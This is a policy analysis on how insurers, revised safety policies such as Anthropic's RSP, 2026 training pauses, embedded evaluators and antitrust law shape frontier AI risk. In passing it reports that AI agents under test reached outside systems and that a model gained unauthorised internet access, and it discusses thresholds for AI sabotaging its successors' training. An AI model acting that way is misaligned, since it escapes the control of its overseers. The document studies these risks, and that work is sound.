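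A developer's shareholders are the first to bear losses that insurance doesn't cover. Anthropic could pay $10 billion from its own funds, so its investors have more reason than an insurer to care about a loss of that size. If the harm exceeded everything the company owned, the victims would bear the rest.

### Exclusions, specialist cover and AIUC-1

Many ordinary business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses from it by default. Insurers have begun to exclude those losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

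A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't add it to any policy. Hunton, a law firm that advises policyholders, says the rollout has been limited so far. It is more worried about older exclusions for cyberattacks, data loss or professional services, which an insurer could apply to an AI incident.

Specialist policies fill some of the gap. Munich Re has offered performance guarantees for AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, for losses when a model performs worse than expected. Hunton warns that some specialist policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain. If applied strictly, that exclusion would rule out every frontier model.

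AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is an attempt to link insurance cover to safety practices. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched it in 2025. An auditor checks a company's controls on data, security, reliability and harmful misuse, and technical tests follow at least every three months. Insurers can use the results when they set terms.

This suits a business that sells a customer-service agent, because the agent's mistakes are small enough to insure and happen often enough to measure. Many such businesses build their agents on another company's model. Certification gives them a reason to prefer a reliable model, but it doesn't show that the model's developer would withhold a more dangerous one.

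### Whether anyone insures a frontier catastrophe

No public evidence suggests that any frontier developer has insurance for more than a small fraction of the losses from a catastrophe. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic adds that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

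In October 2025, OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That would pay for 3 percent of the $10 billion loss in the example. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money for claims instead. Such a fund could compensate victims, but there would be no outside insurer that might insist on an audit.

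### Compulsory cover and public backing

A developer that finds an insurer's conditions too strict can go without insurance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers could then in effect block a model's release by refusing to cover its developer. Weil would also let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe, so that developers pay for running risks too large to insure.

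Nuclear power is the usual precedent for covering losses beyond the insurance market's capacity. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy the maximum private insurance available, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes to a shared fund, which brings total coverage to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety, which supports the industry's system of peer inspection. A similar fund for AI would give careful developers a reason to press careless ones to improve, provided the law required the careless ones to join. But the Act also caps the industry's liability, which weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents.

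Both proposals require someone to price the risk, and the main objection is that insurers lack the data to do so. They normally set premiums from thousands of past claims, and no AI catastrophe has yet led to a claim. Premiums would shut out safe developers if they were far too high, or reward dangerous ones if they were far too low. Nuclear insurers also began with almost no accidents to learn from, so they relied on engineers' inspections. But engineers could trace most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas tests of an AI model can miss some of its abilities.

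More data may not be enough either. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers have done little to make their customers more secure, despite years of claims. Cyber insurers did start requiring multi-factor authentication around 2021, after a run of expensive ransomware attacks. Insurers could similarly learn from ordinary AI accidents which safeguards prevent small losses, but those accidents would help little in pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

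## How companies loosen commitments that rivals do not match

Investors and insurers give a developer little incentive to keep an expensive promise about catastrophic risk, and competing with rivals that never made the promise is a reason to drop it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published wording that lets them do less if other companies do less. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has the longest public record of such changes, with eight revisions in less than three years.

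### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version in mid-November. Readers can use its changelog to separate the revisions that loosened commitments from those that tightened them.

| Version | Stricter | Looser or vaguer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research, written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Six months between full tests instead of three, no automatic safeguards for models that can copy themselves |
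| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Fewer insider threats covered |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Roadmaps, Risk Reports, outside review | No unilateral promise to hold back models until safeguards are adequate |
| 3.1, April 2026 | | Mostly clarifications |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
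| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new biological weapons covers less deadly ones | Same threshold requires a more capable model |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report | Fewer staff see the full report, narrower threshold for AI research |

Many of the early changes had practical reasons. Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between its models and the next threshold, because the science of testing could not support such a precise number. Instead, the company had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. This approach represents the evidence more honestly, but outsiders can check a number much more easily than an argument.

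The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the level 3 safeguards. Until then, the level 3 security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model. Anthropic reasoned that a biological catastrophe would probably require many people to have an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by defeating the filters than through theft. It added that few employees could carry out such a theft. That is only partly reassuring, because one thief could publish the stolen model for everyone.

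When the model came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out another change. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define level 4, including the tests that would warn of it, by the time it reached level 3. It reached level 3 without publishing those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for level 4. The changelog now lists the dropped promise under March 2025, two months before the release.

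Anthropic's earlier promises also made exceptions based on what others did. The first RSP allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that disaster was imminent. A footnote in the October 2024 version added a broader exception. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

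### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still barred the company from training or deploying a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that rule with one list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and another of measures that it thinks the whole industry should take but that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

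The table compares the lists as they stand in version 3.4.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as its present ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous | Yes, without a guarantee |
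| Help for well-funded teams to develop new weapons as deadly as COVID-19 or worse | Extend those safeguards to more kinds of misuse, advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with the fourth of RAND's five security levels | It does not say |
| AI systems that could sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage | Yes, without a guarantee |
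| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research | Log and monitor all critical AI development, fund ambitious security research, test models' alignment | Protection against top-tier states and against the company's own staff, including its chief executive | It does not say |

Anthropic does not say it expects to meet the recommendations at the two thresholds where they are hardest to meet. It says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry on safety at the research threshold.

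### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now relies mainly on publicity to hold itself to its plans. It publishes goals with target dates in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. The company calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is falling short.

At least one goal has led to finished work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It was only moderately confident of doing this by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, after comparing an automated system with nearly five months of bounties on its biological filters. Anthropic chose both the goal and the test, but the goal was specific enough that failure would have been visible.

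The Risk Reports must also cover changes in safeguards and missed Roadmap goals. If Anthropic thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and justifies continuing partly by pointing to the risk from its rivals, it must publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report. For an ordinary report, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the RSP can decide without them.

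An outside review is required when a report covers a "highly capable" model, one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the report's redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require a review of any report, though that review may be private. In a public review, the reviewers read a nearly complete version of the report and publish their comments. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not depend entirely on business from it and similar companies.

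METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) before Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, though METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to METR's findings. The review provided much more scrutiny than a company's own report does, but readers still had to take some of the evidence on trust.

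### A threshold that moved as Anthropic approached it

The threshold for automated research helps determine when outside review is required and when most of the policy's competitor clauses apply, so its definition matters. Under the February 2026 definition, Anthropic would have reached it with a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The company revised the definition in April and again in July.

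Under Version 3.4, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also reached if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. If better methods and more computing power normally improve AI ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

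The July revision excludes speedups from AI tools that only offset a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its earlier rate without AI tools, and the tools restore the earlier rate, then they have doubled the pace of research. But Anthropic has not reached the threshold, because overall progress has not sped up. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and progress at a steady rate might continue at that rate.

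The timing invites suspicion because the new definition took effect on 8 July, and METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of the August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

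However, Anthropic did not use the new definition to delay the decision for long. On 2 November it warned investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had done so. METR published its review between those dates, but the 2 November warning suggests Anthropic was already close to this conclusion.

Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, states that the model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and that it was still "evaluating the implications". It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic considers any existing model "highly capable".

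### When Anthropic must match its rivals

Appendix A of version 3.4 contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic must do | Delay required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
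| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model is careful | Strong evidence that all of them can make a strong argument that risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

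These clauses leave out what may be the most likely situation, in which Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models and one of the rivals is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because it is not well ahead and its competitors are not all careful. The same is true if both rivals are careful but one is too secretive for Anthropic to know it. In terms of the threshold model, Anthropic has promised to adopt the most expensive practice only after every other relevant firm has done so, which means a single holdout releases it from the promise.

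A lead also gives weaker protection than it might seem. If Anthropic pauses development to improve its safeguards and a rival catches up, Anthropic may resume before the work is finished.

However, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the clauses do not cover. The six-week training delay it announced in November 2026 was such a case. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed training to meet a higher safety standard of its own.

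### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserved

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to reduce the safeguards it requires for a type of risk if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

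These conditions are demanding, and the promise to announce the change is especially useful because outsiders would know when to start asking questions. But OpenAI itself judges the overall risk. It reportedly published a new framework on 18 November 2026, so the 2025 conditions may no longer apply.

Google DeepMind's wording from February 2025 is broader. The company describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would do society little good if other developers did not provide similar protection. It also says that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether organisations across the field adopt similar ones. It names no standard of evidence and does not promise to stay ahead of the least careful company, so outsiders would find it hard to show that it had misused the exception.

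### Two companies that match each other

A safety policy that depends on rivals' safeguards can raise or lower safety. Suppose two companies rate their safeguards from 0 to 100, with A at 90 and B at 80. Each company's policy allows it to match a rival's stronger safeguards or drop to one point above a rival's weaker ones.

If B uses the upward clause, it rises to 90 and both companies stay there. If A uses the downward clause first, it drops to 81. B can't then use its own downward clause because A is still more careful, so A stays at 81 and B at 80. The rules allow both outcomes, but B has to spend money to reach the better one, while A saves money by moving to the worse one.

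The decline stops only because each company knows how good the other's safeguards are. Suppose instead that each underestimates its rival by five points. If B is at 80, A thinks B is at 75 and drops to 76. B then thinks A is at 71 and drops to 72, and A drops to 68. Each company moves to four points below its rival's last position while believing that it is the safer of the two.

The same error also weakens the upward clause, because B would think A was at 85 and raise its safeguards only to that level. If B needed strong evidence before acting, it might not raise them at all. Companies should therefore need strong evidence to lower their safeguards and much less to raise them. OpenAI's 2025 clause requires strong evidence to lower them. Anthropic's fails the test because it requires strong evidence before the company has to match anyone, while its rules on using rivals' risk as a justification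 set no similar standard of proof.

### The dispute over the rewrite

Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would be unable to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

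Karnofsky also gives a reason for loosening commitments that would apply even without competitors. No company could meet some of the old targets, such as security against the most capable states. Staff who assess a model under such a policy know that a finding of high risk would trigger a requirement nobody can meet, so they are under pressure to find that the model falls short of the threshold or that weak safeguards are good enough. A company can report the danger more candidly if doing so does not force it to stop.

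The events of November 2026 fit this argument. Anthropic declared that it had reached its most serious threshold when doing so did not automatically require it to stop. The same events also illustrate critics' complaint that a company can now make that declaration and carry on.

Tech Trenches, a personal blog, argues that nobody lied and Anthropic's reasoning was sound, but that the company still dropped its pledge once keeping it became a disadvantage. The blog finds this more worrying than bad faith. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it removed it, though the blog admits that these figures do not show that money caused the change.

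A more specific objection is that Anthropic could have kept the general rule and waited. It wrote in the policy that the situation it feared, in which it pauses and careless rivals race ahead, "has not yet arisen", and its earlier footnote already allowed it to lower its safeguards if that happened. The best reply is that a company that waits until a promise is about to cost it money will seem to be making excuses and will have to write the new rules in a hurry.

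Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. The list includes the rewrite. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had created a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he considers weaker than the RSP because it has no binding rules on models used only inside the company. If regulators enforce that framework rather than the RSP, Anthropic could break a promise in the RSP without breaking the law. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including strict biological filters, a delayed model and support for California's law. Mowshowitz agrees that these sacrifices were substantial. They are good evidence that Anthropic often acts carefully without a binding promise, but they don't address Calvin's complaint about the promise itself.

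Williams and Freund of GovAI narrowly side with Anthropic. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, and they value the Roadmap and Risk Reports, although both still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. They think whether the rewrite does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. They hope that rivals will copy the new reports, but fear that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements.

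That fear is hard to test, because other companies began loosening their commitments before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. Google DeepMind published its exception in February 2025 and OpenAI published its own that April. By August 2025, xAI had dropped its commitment to outside red-team tests. If any of them borrowed the idea of an exception from Anthropic, the source would have been the October 2024 footnote, written when the RSP still contained its promise to pause.

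Anthropic may change the policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the company is considering an update intended to keep humans in control of how it develops frontier models. Anthropic told investors that it does not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design its successors without meaningful human oversight. A rule requiring that oversight would be a new limit on Anthropic's own conduct, and rivals that automate more of their research would put the rule under the same pressure as the old promise to pause.

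## Whether rivals follow when one developer slows down

Delay is the hardest safety practice to spread because it puts a developer at a greater disadvantage with each rival that keeps working. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, by contrast, requires the same extra computing whatever other companies do.

Suppose a developer stops training for six weeks. It has four close rivals, and each one that keeps training has an independent 20 percent chance of overtaking it in that time.

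| Rivals that carry on | Chance that at least one overtakes |
|---|---|
| Four | 59% |
| Three | 49% |
| Two | 36% |
| One | 20% |
| None | 0% |

The first rival to join the pause lowers the risk by about 10 percentage points, and the last lowers it by 20. Because the first companies to join still face most of the risk, a pause is unlikely to spread one company at a time.

StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial". He reasons that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over another American company, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one. How much ground a developer immediately loses in a short delay therefore depends mostly on what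 a handful of American companies do.

### The slowdowns of 2026

During 2026, AI agents being tested reached systems outside the companies testing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the second half of the year.

| Announced | What stopped | For how long | What continued | Stated reason | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Some training to prepare models for release, and its largest training run of that kind | About two weeks for the first; the large run was still on hold that day | Use of its Astra model with tools, under new monitoring | Astra's possible hacking ability and the Hugging Face breach | Anthropic released new models in early September |
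| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No published end date | Work on less capable models | Safety and security work, after a model gained unauthorised internet access | Google released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October, and Anthropic released two models on 9 November |
| Anthropic, 26 October, with details on 30 November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Sales and releases of other models | Better protection of the model's weights, better alignment | Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November; OpenAI proposed shared limits on 30 November |
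| Anthropic, 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Sales of existing models | Risk of misuse | No matching step known by early December |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days per model, as a trial | Safety, security and alignment research | To slow the process in which AI improves its successors | No matching step known by early December |

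In August, OpenAI slowed reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. This stage follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model produces and adds about 20 percent to the computing required. On the same hardware, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks. The need for extra computing lasts much longer than a two-week pause.

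It is unclear when OpenAI's September pause ended. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, describes the pause in the past tense but gives no end date. OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December, so it had probably resumed at least some of the paused work.

Google's releases do not prove that it refused to slow down, because it probably trained those models months earlier, and it could have delayed a later training run without telling anyone. But Google has given no sign of a delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI.

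Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small restriction. If the company trains a new frontier model every three months, its capability researchers lose access to the newest one about 15 percent of the time, and can use the previous model while they wait. A rival that copied the rule would lose little, so the rule should spread more easily than a six-week delay. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait.

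### A promise that OpenAI matched in a day

On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the three steps he proposed: companies would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

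Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first partner. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also said that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

The negotiations with evaluators were difficult. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, and OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, 65 days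 after the pledge.

METR sent a team of six to Anthropic, and Apollo Research, a nonprofit-founded evaluator of deceptive behaviour in AI, sent a team of six to OpenAI. The two cases are useful to compare because the teams were the same size.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four months |
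| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Four set questions about whether models try to undermine their safeguards, no internal Slack messages |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Free discussion only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

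Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks of OpenAI's other three assessors. METR examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce looks for gaps in its alignment tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access.

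Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that talking with employees helps outsiders find their blind spots, but that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to do so. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

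Anthropic has not given every evaluator the same terms as METR either. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, reviews one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient.

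Google, Meta and xAI have done less. They signed the White House accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, but none appears to have announced an embedded evaluator by early December. Google and Meta had earlier joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. xAI did not take part. That study came about six months before Amodei's pledge, so it was not a response to it.

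### Imitation or a reaction to the same events

An incident gives every developer a reason to act, so they may all act at about the same time without copying one another. Imitation is a more likely explanation when a company adopts a rival's particular solution soon after the rival does.

OpenAI's two pauses were mainly reactions to problems with its own models. The first also came before Amodei's essay, so he can't have prompted it. Anthropic's reason for delaying is less clear. Amodei stressed that no security incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic may have followed OpenAI's example from September, but the year's incidents had also given it good reason to improve its security.

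Altman's promise of embedded evaluators is a much clearer case of imitation, since he adopted Anthropic's specific idea within a day. The programme that followed had other causes too. OpenAI linked it to the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's pledge. The incidents had also strengthened the case for this kind of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Competition may therefore explain the speed of the promise better than it explains what OpenAI eventually delivered.

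Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how he thinks competition spreads safety practices. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is the only source for this account and has an obvious interest in it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance.

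Amodei concedes that although a company leading the industry can do more to pull others towards better practices, its lead also speeds up the race. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race on capabilities as well as safety, and that this isn't worth it if even the best safety standards are still inadequate.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI responded to the disadvantage of acting alone by proposing common rules. In the essay of 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how far AI can surpass people, which could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they can reliably monitor what a model does.

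Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published eight days earlier. He wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring had to improve before each step.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens in a text. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens.

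A numerical limit has advantages over a threshold such as "meaningful help to novices", because developers can measure a number throughout training and notice when they are close to the limit. But companies can't simply compare the perplexities they report, because models divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total uncertainty of 1,200 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. The first divides the passage into 600 tokens, which gives 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4. The second divides it into 400, which gives 3 bits per token and a perplexity of 8.

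Measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token would solve that problem. The companies would also have to use the same text, and it could not have been in any of their models' training data, since a model predicts memorised text very well. A trusted outsider could keep a passage of text secret and use it to run the test at each company.

The harder problem is that perplexity is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Reinforcement learning, better tools or more time to reason can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a more dangerous model. OpenAI has good reason to insist on other tests, but companies could also disagree about each test added.

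OpenAI has published its perplexity scores over time, although it considers them commercially sensitive. Rivals can publish theirs without slowing down. The essay gives no number for the first threshold and does not commit OpenAI to stopping there if others continue. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea".

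Limits that cover only American companies may also provide too little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

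### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements to limit output are among the most suspect. If two developers agreed to delay their next models, customers could argue that the companies were agreeing to withhold better products.

A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court rejected the claim that competition itself was the danger. Companies can attract scrutiny even for agreeing to a stricter standard. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had reached a deal with California on vehicle emissions, but dropped the case the next year.

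Amodei sought an antitrust waiver so that AI companies could coordinate. The argument against needing one is that much useful coordination is already legal. A company may slow down on its own, even if it hopes that rivals will follow. Companies may jointly ask the government for a law. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard against its harm to competition, so a common perplexity test or set of terms for evaluators could well survive a challenge.

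These arguments are much weaker for an agreement on how long everyone will stop training, the practice that most needs coordination. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer does not bind private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses. Congress could remove that risk with an exemption, but it would have to write the exemption narrowly, or companies might use safety talks to coordinate prices or release dates.

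### The charge of self-interest

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic's delay was good publicity for a company that had listed its shares eleven days earlier. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when the security work is finished. Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk and later to the public as leadership on safety. It also kept releasing products, including two models ten days before the listing.

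Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects to the legislation Amodei wants. Freedom Bunker reports his argument that rules for companies that can afford many lawyers would let the leading developers write them and shut out newcomers.

The answer to Le Pogam depends on who slows down. If every developer stops for six weeks, the leader stays ahead, which suits it. If one company stops alone, its rivals can catch up. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months. This delay is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than its support for a rule that would bind every developer.

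Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something, since the delay appears in Anthropic's prospectus. Its complaint that outsiders can't check the dates is stronger, but embedded evaluators could partly answer it. METR's team at Anthropic could ask to see the original training schedule and find out what the company did with the extra weeks. Anthropic has given up the right to veto what METR publishes about the company's practices.

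## Developers that have not adopted the practices

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks. METR's and Zhu's collections contain no framework from the other six developers in this table. Five are Chinese and the sixth, Mistral, is French. All six release open-weight models.

| Developer | Safety framework | Report on its newest model | Outside testing before release |
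|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR studied its internal models in early 2026 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Yes | California requires a risk summary | METR studied their internal models in early 2026 |
| xAI | Yes | California requires a risk summary | Unclear; it did not join METR's study |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | None in either collection | Model card for GLM-5.3 | Selected security partners, before the weights came out |
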